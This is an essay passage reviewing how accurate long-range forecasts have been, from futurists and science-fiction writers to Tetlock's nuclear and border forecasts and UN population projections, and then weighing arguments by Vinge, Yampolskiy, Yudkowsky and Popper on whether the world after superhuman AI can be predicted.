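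Even deciding what counts as a prediction is difficult. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked AI models to list the predictions in one newspaper article by Isaac Asimov. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17, depending on the run. A later model, o1, was more consistent. In a typical run, ten of the predictions it found matched ones that human readers had listed, and it gave seven of those the same score as the readers did.

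No single percentage can therefore sum up Kurzweil's record, but the scorers agree that it is far below the 86% he gave himself. *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy* reports that another futurist rated his own forecasts from the 1990s similarly highly, with 66% correct and 22% essentially correct.

### The Year 2000

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is easier to score because it lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking), with 3 meaning "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 were.

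The experts gave their best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation (listed twice), the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

Whether 45% is a good result depends on how likely each innovation seemed in 1967, and nobody polled other experts at the time. But we can compare the result with what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that one could find a responsible person who would call each innovation very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 of the 100 cases. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) considered whether this meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. He pointed to a second list of 25 "less likely"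 innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour correspond to a probability of 83%. If the innovations on the second list were less likely than those on the first, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the original 100 a probability above 83%.

Muehlhauser concluded that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They were overconfident even on a milder reading in which "very likely" meant 65% to 90%. Their list would still have been a fairly good guide in 1967 to what to study, but anyone who bet at their odds would have lost heavily.

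### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people could say anything useful about technology decades ahead. He commissioned Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They had made many predictions but were famous for their stories, so choosing them would not favour people who happened to be right. Arb searched only their non-fiction, covering 475 books, essays and interviews, about a third of the total.

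Arb scored each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). The table gives Karnofsky's figures for predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluding the ambiguous cases and near misses.

| Author | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
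|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and photographs and read passages from books. He also predicted that vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location, but he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein correctly predicted, among other things, that there would be no time travel.

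Karnofsky called the overall record "mediocre" but not hopeless. He argued that forecasts of transformative AI should do better because the forecasters spend far longer studying the evidence and give probabilities for their predictions. He would still take these forecasts seriously if they were only as good as Asimov's, with an even chance of being right on hard questions.

Luu thought this reading was too generous. Among the predictions that Arb marked as right, he found a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and a statement that something "may well" happen, which nothing could prove false. He also thought near misses should count as misses. Counting all the ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong lowers the authors' combined score only modestly, from 44% to 37%, so the vague predictions marked as right are a bigger problem than the near misses.

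The predictions most relevant to forecasts of when AI will arrive are difficult ones about technology that gave a definite date. Arb found only 18 of these that it could mark right or wrong, and 11 were right. Most of the other predictions had no date, so Arb gave each one a time horizon typical of its author. The overall scores are therefore better evidence of whether the writers foresaw the right things than of whether they knew when to expect them.

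Luu also looked for people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. Yegge knew his field well, while Caplan mostly bet against dramatic claims. Luu remembered both because they had done well, so their records can't be used to estimate how often experts succeed. Most of Yegge's predictions also covered only the next five to ten years, and Caplan, using his method, would identify a great change only when it was already very likely.

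### Whether technology is easier to foresee than its effects

People often say that futurists can foresee inventions but not what society will do with them. Arb's categories allow a rough test of this claim because they separate predictions about what technology could do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture. Subtracting the technology figures from the totals gives the scores for predictions about economic and cultural effects.

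| Author | What technology could do | Its economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted technology better than society. Even if near misses and ambiguous cases count as misses, 42% of the technology predictions were right, against 31% of the social ones. This only moderately supports the common claim that forecasters do better on technology, because Clarke made most of the technology predictions, and many were about rockets, a subject he knew well. The social predictions may also have been harder. Arb left out predictions unrelated to technology, so the figures don't cover forecasts of population or war.

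Of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, Armstrong's assessors gave the best ratings to two about society. Kurzweil had predicted that there would still be a human underclass, and that privacy would remain a major political issue even though people used nearly unbreakable encryption. In both cases, he expected an existing problem to continue. His worst failures were predictions of inventions that would change how people talk, learn and have sex. It seems easier to foresee that a social problem will last than how an invention will change people's habits.

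Kahn and Wiener thought that large, slow trends, such as those behind city planning or population policy, were easier to project than complex sequences of unique events, such as those in international relations. On this view, some social questions are easier to predict than some technical ones. The arrival of superhuman AI involves both trends and unique events, since computing power grows as a trend but a particular discovery can come early or late.

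### Whether forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes

Critics sometimes attribute dates like 2045 to the forecasters' own hopes. Kevin Kelly named this idea the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers tended to expect this around the time they themselves would turn 70. A forecaster who hopes to escape death this way has a reason to choose the latest date at which they could still expect to be alive.

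The loose claim that forecasters predict AI within their own lifetimes is almost impossible to disprove, because anyone aged 45 who predicts AI in 20 years expects to be alive to see it, whatever their motive. A proper test has to check whether predictions cluster near the end of the forecaster's expected life.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to test the proposed law that forecasters tend to predict it will arrive just before their own deaths. They assumed that each forecaster would live to 80 and compared the year of expected death with the predicted date. The gaps varied widely and did not cluster just before the expected year of death, so the evidence did not support the law. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Grace (2016), of AI Impacts, later reported an error in the paper, so its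 exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

A single case can easily mislead when testing the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict major technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, forecast human-level AI for 2029, when he would turn 81, and the singularity for 2045, when he would turn 97. The first date fits the law well and the second fits it less well, so a critic could choose whichever suited the argument.

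Predicted dates for AI can be unreliable even without a link to the forecaster's lifespan. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) reported that predictions of when AI would arrive did not converge on any date, and that experts showed no visible advantage over other people. A forecaster may choose a date about 20 years away because it is near enough to matter but far enough away to avoid embarrassment soon, or because it is an honest guess about a hard problem. We cannot tell which from the distribution of dates.

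### The 2022 tournament and its results

Most of the futurists gave no probabilities, which makes it hard to tell a bad forecast from a reasonable one that was unlucky. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in the summer and autumn of 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts did give probabilities for threats to humanity up to 2100, and tried to change one another's minds. They also answered questions that could be settled within a few years, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of these in 2025.

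The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI. Four questions concerned AI's results in competition mathematics, in exams across many subjects, in reading comprehension and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

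An event with a 2.3% probability should still happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone would not prove much. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because anyone who misjudged the pace of language model progress would have been wrong about all four.

Forecast errors over three years can show that people misjudged the recent pace of AI, but not how far to move a date 25 years away, because that depends on why the forecasts were wrong. Suppose that in 2022 someone expected one milestone in 2035 and AGI in 2050, and the milestone came in 2025. If AI is advancing faster than this person expected by a constant factor, the milestone took 3 years instead of 13, so AGI should take 6 to 7 years instead of 28 and arrive around 2028. If a single breakthrough brought the milestone forward by ten years, AGI should also come ten years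 earlier, in 2040. If AI is unusually good at tasks with clear right answers, such as exam questions, and AGI depends on other abilities, 2050 may still be a sensible date.

Three years of test scores are consistent with all of these explanations. The timing of AGI also depends on factors that had little time to change between 2022 and 2025, such as how long investors will keep paying for larger data centres and how governments will respond. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how dangerous they expected the century to be, so the scores do not yet show whose long-range forecasts to prefer.

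## How accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach, but much faster in some subjects than in others. In 1958 the United Nations projected the world's population in 2000 to within 4%, while experts on world politics have struggled to beat simple rules of thumb when forecasting five years ahead. A forecast made today about 2050 looks 24 years ahead, and researchers have scored a few sets of forecasts that reach that far. All of them cover periods in which the world kept working much as before, so they show how well people can forecast without a fundamental change in how the world works.

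### Two ways that errors grow

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If a forecaster's measurement of the present is wrong by a small amount e, the error after a time t is about

e × exp(Lt)

where L, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which two nearly identical starting points drift apart. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, E, and that takes a time of ln(E/e)/L. Measuring the present ten times better adds ln(10)/L to this time, however good the measurement already was.

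In an invented example, errors in a weather forecast double every two days, which makes L about 0.35 per day. A forecaster whose temperature readings are off by 0.1 °C, and who can tolerate an error of 5 °C, can forecast about 11 days ahead. Readings ten times more accurate extend this to 18 days, and readings a hundred times more accurate to 25. The error eventually stops growing because temperatures stay within their normal range, and from then on the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. The average itself remains predictable, so London will almost certainly be warmer in July 2050 than in January 2050, though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day that year.

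When a forecast extends a trend, the error comes from the growth rate. If two forecasters agree on today's average income but assume growth rates that differ by one percentage point a year, their forecasts will differ by a factor of about 1.3 after 25 years and about 2.1 after 75. An error of d in the annual growth rate puts the forecast off by a factor of roughly exp(dt) after t years.

The two formulas look alike, but study can reduce d, the forecaster's error, and not L, which is a property of the system. Halving d doubles the time before the forecast is wrong by a given factor. Better knowledge therefore extends the forecast of a trend much further than that of a chaotic system. However, a long-run growth rate is hard to estimate, and small changes in it can change the forecast greatly.

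Forecasts of events are similarly sensitive to small differences in yearly probability. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance of it happening at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 0.5% a year it is 39%, and at 2% it is 87%, yet few people can tell those two yearly risks apart.

### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

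The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades scoring experts' predictions about world politics. In a 2015 book, he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses. He had then published almost no results for predictions more than five years ahead. But some of his early questions ran for 25 years, and the last of these came due in 2022.

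*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. In 1988, 13 people estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered a similar set of questions and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some forecasters were specialists, such as the 15 who had studied nuclear weapons or their spread professionally, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

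Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years ahead, so a question like that would have favoured the sceptics. A question about whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb would have been too easy. They settled on kinds of change that occurred in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including those about Sudan and about Russia and Ukraine.

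The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a forecast about something that happened gave a higher probability than a forecast about something that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The AUC does not measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall, so the table also gives the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower Brier scores are better. The last column shows the Brier score of a simple rule that gives every case the same probability, based on how often such changes occurred.

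| Forecasts | AUC, 5 years | AUC, 25 years | Brier score, 25 years | Simple rule, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons were almost as accurate 25 years ahead as five years ahead. On borders, specialist knowledge gave no advantage, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast. Both groups beat the simple rule on both subjects at 25 years, even though the rule had an unfair advantage because it used the actual number of changes.

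The specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India an average chance of 71% to 75% of becoming declared nuclear powers within 25 years, compared with 51% to 54% from the generalists. They also gave lower probabilities than the generalists to most of the countries that never did. Their least accurate forecast was for Iran, which they gave a 52% chance but which did not build a weapon. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if it had, the specialists' lead grew slightly.

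These results rest on cases of proliferation in just three countries, and only one of them, Pakistan, tested a weapon within five years of a forecast. The specialists' score of 0.98 at five years therefore depends entirely on how they rated Pakistan in 1997, and the fall to 0.97 is weak evidence of how fast their accuracy declines. People also spent only about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who saw a 3% risk had to enter zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. More time and finer steps might have improved the scores, though they might also have helped the generalists catch up.

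The specialists stayed ahead even when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the hard cases, first the three countries that built weapons and then a wider set that included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This tested whether the specialists had done well only because most of the countries were easy to rule out.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists put it at 5% and generalists at 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack occurred, but they would have scored worse than the generalists if one had. Forecasters who do best in a quiet period may simply be those who most readily dismiss the risk of catastrophe. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes these dismissals more heavily. Under the Brier score, the penalty for giving 1% to an event that then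 happens is 0.98, compared with 0.81 for giving it 10%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalties are 4.6 and 2.3.

They also extended their error curves beyond the data. On the extended curves, shortly after 50 years, forecasts about borders become no better than answering 50% to every question, while specialists on nuclear weapons still beat that strategy after a century. A curve fitted to three horizons is weak support for a claim about 2097, when the last of the questions about nuclear war resolves.

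### Why expertise helped with bombs but not with borders

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues replied to three political scientists who had commented on the study. One of them, Daniel Treisman, argued that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them. A specialist can check one by one whether the materials, skills and political decisions needed for a bomb are in place. Borders, however, change for many unrelated reasons, and few people know the local politics of Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Spain equally well. Treisman added that looking further ahead does not always make forecasting harder. In his own research, the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to predict over long periods than over short ones.

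Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists had reasoned from a general theory that any country with dangerous neighbours and the necessary technology will eventually want its own bomb. The forecasts partly support this. For eight countries that fit the theory but never declared themselves nuclear powers, generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists in all cases except Germany and Iran. They gave Taiwan 7% against the specialists' 1%, and Iraq 49% against 37%. The specialists also considered what held countries back, such as sanctions, military threats and domestic politics.

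Poast, the third commentator, thought the nuclear questions favoured specialists because they were technical, but he doubted that yes-or-no questions were the right ones to ask. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, he argued that a good theory produces conditional forecasts. His example was John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. Many people count this as a failure because the major powers of Western and Central Europe stayed at peace. Poast calls it quite accurate, since NATO grew instead of dissolving. That is too generous, because NATO's survival left the forecast untested. Poast is right, however, that conditional forecasts are more useful to governments, which want to know what would raise or lower a risk. Tetlock and colleagues accepted this point and acknowledged a wide gap between what forecasters can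 score and what policymakers need.

### Population projections

World population is the best-known success of long-range forecasting. According to the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the United Nations projected in 1958 that the population in 2000 would be 6.28 billion, 3.6% more than its later estimate of 6.06 billion. The UN's projections for 2000 were off by 2.8% on average, and the worst, from 1968, was 7% too high. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) used newer population estimates and found that most projections since 1968 had been within 1% or 2%, and none had been off by more than 5%.

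Errors for single countries were much larger. On average they rose from about 5% in five-year projections to 17% in 30-year projections. For countries in the Middle East and North Africa, 25-year projections were off by nearly 25%.

Projections are more accurate for the world's population than for individual countries for several reasons. Overestimates for some countries cancel underestimates for others. Migration, whose direction forecasters got right in only 60% of cases, moves people between countries without changing the total. Populations also turn over slowly, since most people alive today will still be alive in 30 years. For major regions, projections of the number of people aged roughly 15 to 64 were within 2%, because most of them had already been born when the projections were made. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, demographers expected more births and more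 deaths than occurred, so they projected 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 or over.

The small errors in the total make the forecasting look more impressive than it was. World population grew by about a fifth in the 1950s, from 2.5 to 3 billion. Four more decades at that pace would have brought it to 6.2 billion in 2000, so extending the trend would have been as accurate as the United Nations' 1958 projection. The 1968 projection is better evidence of skill, even though its error was larger. Population was then growing by about 2.1% a year, and extending that rate would have given about 6.9 billion, twice the demographers' error. The demographers did better because they expected birth rates to fall, although they underestimated how fast.

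Demographers disagree about how far ahead their projections remain useful. Keilman (1998) writes that earlier forecasts for industrialised countries gave useful information for perhaps 10 to 15 years, "but certainly not longer". The National Research Council reports that some demographers would stop at about 30 years, but it argues that a longer projection is acceptable if it comes with an honest range, because readers can then decide when the range has become too wide. Long-range projections can also change quickly. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing. In 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s.

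### Economic growth

Forecasts of economic output can't start from a known base the way population forecasts start from people who are already alive, and errors in the growth rate compound over time. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) puts the median growth of world output per person at 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Over 90 years, that spread in growth rates produces a wide range of possible output levels.

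| Growth a year | Output per person in 2100, compared with 2010 |
|---|---|
| 1.0% (one standard deviation below) | 2.4 times |
| 2.1% (median) | 6.5 times |
| 3.2% (one standard deviation above) | 17 times |

If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, growth still has about a one-in-three chance of falling outside this range. Christensen and colleagues note that earlier forecasts implied much less uncertainty, which matters for estimates of climate damage because a richer world may emit far more carbon.

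Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, used records from 1900 to 2017 to model 113 countries together, so that each country's history helps to forecast the others. This gave narrower forecast ranges than modelling each country alone, but the ranges for the next hundred years were still very wide. A century of records contains only one hundred-year period, so even a large collection of data gives little direct evidence about growth over that length of time.

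A wide forecast range can still represent uncertainty accurately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tests standard statistical models by making forecasts from old data and comparing them with what happened up to 50 years later. Each forecast was a range that should contain the true value 68% of the time. For growth, inflation and labour productivity, the ranges from several models contained it close to 68% of the time in the median country. Results for individual countries varied considerably, so a government could not assume that the range for its own economy was equally reliable. Even a range that contains the true value as often as it should can be too wide to help anyone choose between two policies.

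### Why older forecasts teach so little

In 2019, Muehlhauser tried to find out how well long-range forecasting works for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead when making grants. Although thousands of old predictions are in print, he concluded that past forecasting exercises could teach him little.

Many of the predictions were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 did not define a high-IQ machine. Others were precise but hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000, but the two sources that researchers found gave figures for other years. Like the futurists, these forecasters seldom stated probabilities. Their predictions usually could not be compared with those of a simple method, so it is impossible to tell skill from easy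 questions. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, since hardly anyone planned to check the answers. Where one method seemed to beat another, the studies could not show why because they were not experiments. The old questions and methods may also have differed too much from a grant-maker's to be a useful guide.

Tetlock's work avoids most of these faults, so Muehlhauser gave it more weight than the rest. He also re-examined the common claim that Tetlock had shown experts' accuracy falling to chance within five years, and found that accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. The later 25-year results strengthen his doubts about the claim.

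Open Philanthropy has also scored its own predictions. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 of them and found no clear link between accuracy and how far ahead they looked, but this offers limited reassurance. The average Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, and only 13% of the organisation's predictions looked four or more years ahead. Staff also chose what to predict and usually scored their own answers. Prieto suspects that they avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless, so the long-range questions they did answer may have been easier in other ways.

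Questions with a fixed deadline can exaggerate how much accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether a large earthquake will strike a region before the end of the year. In January the forecaster has to consider twelve months of risk, but by December they already know what happened in eleven of those months. Accuracy therefore improves steadily through the year, even if earthquakes next week are exactly as hard to predict as earthquakes next autumn.

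Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first superforecasters in a tournament called the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at picking the likelier answer. Superforecasters did much better, and they were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, but most of the questions lasted only one to six months, so the tournament cannot show how superforecasters would do over 25 years.

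### How far ahead forecasts have beaten a simple rule

The feasibility of long-range forecasting depends on the question. The Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, but nobody knows how a coin tossed then will land. A researcher can therefore make forecasters look excellent or useless on average by choosing which questions to include. It makes more sense to ask, for each subject, how far ahead people have forecast better than a rule that needs no knowledge of the subject.

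| Subject | Simple rule | How far ahead forecasters beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of leader, policy and economic indicators | Past frequencies | Experts had trouble even within 5 years |
| Questions in the Good Judgment Project | Chance | About 1 year, for superforecasters |
| Border changes | Actual frequency of change | 25 years, by a small margin |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Actual frequency of change | 25 years, by a wide margin for specialists |
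| World population | Constant growth rate | 32 years from 1968, but not over 42 years from 1958 |
| Economic growth over several decades | Past average | Not shown at any distance |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because some of the rules are harder to beat than others. For nuclear weapons, borders and the Good Judgment Project, the figure is the furthest ahead anyone has scored forecasts, so the true limit could be longer. The forecasts that succeed furthest ahead are about things that change slowly. Most people alive now will still be alive in 25 years, borders usually stay where they are, and a country needs years to build a nuclear bomb.

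The table has no row for the arrival of a new technology because there is no agreed simple rule for how often a predicted invention should appear on time.

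## The argument that the world after superhuman AI cannot be predicted

Every long-range forecast that researchers have scored was about a world run by people. Vinge thought experience of that world would be useless once more intelligent minds took over, and that nobody could know anything about the world they would make. Others have reached similar conclusions by reasoning from chess, the growth of knowledge and the failures of economic models. These arguments show that nobody can foresee certain things, such as particular inventions, but not that nobody can foresee anything.

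### Vinge's opaque wall and the goldfish

Vinge first ran into the problem when writing fiction. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about connecting a brain to computer databases. The important sequel would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried to write something similar, and the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", according to a passage by Vinge quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*.

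By 1993 Vinge thought that other science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their stories millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon ended in the unknowable. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quotes a line from one of Vinge's novels that explains why: extrapolation breaks down, and the new models that must replace the old ones "are beyond our intelligence".

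1. People predict the future with models drawn from a past in which human beings were the most intelligent agents.
2. After the singularity, more intelligent minds will drive events, so these models will fail.
3. The models that would work are too difficult for human beings.
4. Therefore people cannot know anything about the world after the singularity.

The second premise is too broad, because many models do not depend on who is most intelligent. For example, an AI becoming more intelligent than astronomers would not make their eclipse tables wrong. Novelists' experience is also weak evidence for the conclusion, because a novelist has to invent particular thoughts and conversations. A forecaster can predict that a company will make a profit without predicting what will be said at its board meetings.

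Vinge supported the third premise with an analogy, which More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought earlier technical progress had put people in Twain's position, but the singularity would put them in the goldfish's.

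This argument overlooks that people can sometimes predict what they do not understand. A goldfish can learn that food arrives when a person approaches the tank, although it has no idea of shops, money or pets. The analogy also leaves out that people are building the AI, whereas goldfish had no influence on how humans turned out and do not know how humans work.

Vinge made the claim more strongly at some times than at others. In Kelly's *Singular Visionary* (1995), an interview for the magazine *Wired*, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He later told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview that the world afterwards would be unknowable "to people on our side of the singularity", which leaves open that people on the other side might understand it. In his notes for a conference speech, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he claimed only that the world would be "intrinsically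 less knowable/predictable" than after earlier technological advances.

Vinge also made predictions about the period he called unknowable. In the 1993 essay, he expected superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. These predictions may be wrong, but he would have had no reason to make them if he thought the period was completely unpredictable.

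### The chess argument

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could have predicted all its moves could have played as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. None of its programmers could play that well, so none of them could have predicted all its moves. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned this reasoning into a proof by contradiction about superhuman AI.

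1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of an AI that is more intelligent than any person.
2. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the AI.
3. By definition, no person is.
4. Therefore no person can accurately predict the AI's decisions.

The proof works only if "accurately" means getting all or nearly all of the decisions right. A beginner can predict Deep Blue's next move with certainty when it has only one legal move, and can often guess that it will recapture when its queen is taken. Yampolskiy accepts this limit. He claims that nobody can predict the specific actions "precisely and consistently", but he allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

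The proof also applies only to people working without help. Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted any of its moves by running a second copy of the program. Someone with a copy of a superhuman AI could do the same, but a forecaster writing before the AI exists cannot.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky answers the chess argument by saying that an observer can predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too poor a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same next move for either. He still expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. His belief that Kasparov is the better player consists of this expectation, and a loss for Kasparov would count against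 it.

Chess ratings work in the same way. In the Elo system, which most chess organisations use, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an average score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or strategy. By contrast, suppose an observer could guess each of the stronger player's moves with 90% accuracy, which is far better than a weak player could manage. If the errors were independent, the observer would get all the moves of a 40-move game right only about 1.5% of the time.

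Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable than the observer, the observer becomes less confident about the agent's exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue to show that an observer knows more about Deep Blue than the odds of each move. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the observer, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using whatever probabilities the observer has assigned. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, it has probably seen something the observer missed, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A perfect reasoner could work out the likely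 result from the odds of every move in every possible position. People cannot do that much calculation, so knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win, and is good at it, gives them information that their guesses about single moves leave out.

### When the answer works outside chess

*Belief in Intelligence* also gives the example of a friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. For that, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

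With superhuman AI, the first of these conditions is the hardest to meet. The rules of chess define winning, so everyone knows a chess program's goal. Yampolskiy points out that people may know an AI system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. If the passenger did not know the friend's destination, confidence in the friend's driving would not help predict where the car would end up. Even when the goal is clear, there are many ways to reach it. Yampolskiy adds that most would have harmful side effects, which an observer who can foresee only the final result will miss.

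The method is also of little use for predicting a contest between equals. When two players have the same rating, the Elo formula gives each an average score of 0.5, however strong they both are. If several superhuman AIs with conflicting goals emerged at about the same time, knowing all their goals would not be enough to predict which would succeed.

Chess is also closed off from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. The novice can be confident of this because the program's means are limited. It would be harder to list what an AI could not do if it could run companies, design machines and persuade people.

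A reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* thought it unremarkable that someone could predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can predict next week's room temperature, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The comparison suggests that such predictions depend less on intelligence than on control. The room won't reach 20°C if the heating is too weak for a cold winter, and a superhuman AI could also fail if its task was beyond its powers.

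### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Long before Vinge, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that history was unpredictable, for reasons unrelated to superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that history follows laws towards a necessary end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he found this belief in Plato, Hegel and Marx and thought it had helped to produce totalitarian governments. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* by naimisha_forest quotes the outline of his proof that history cannot be predicted.

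1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

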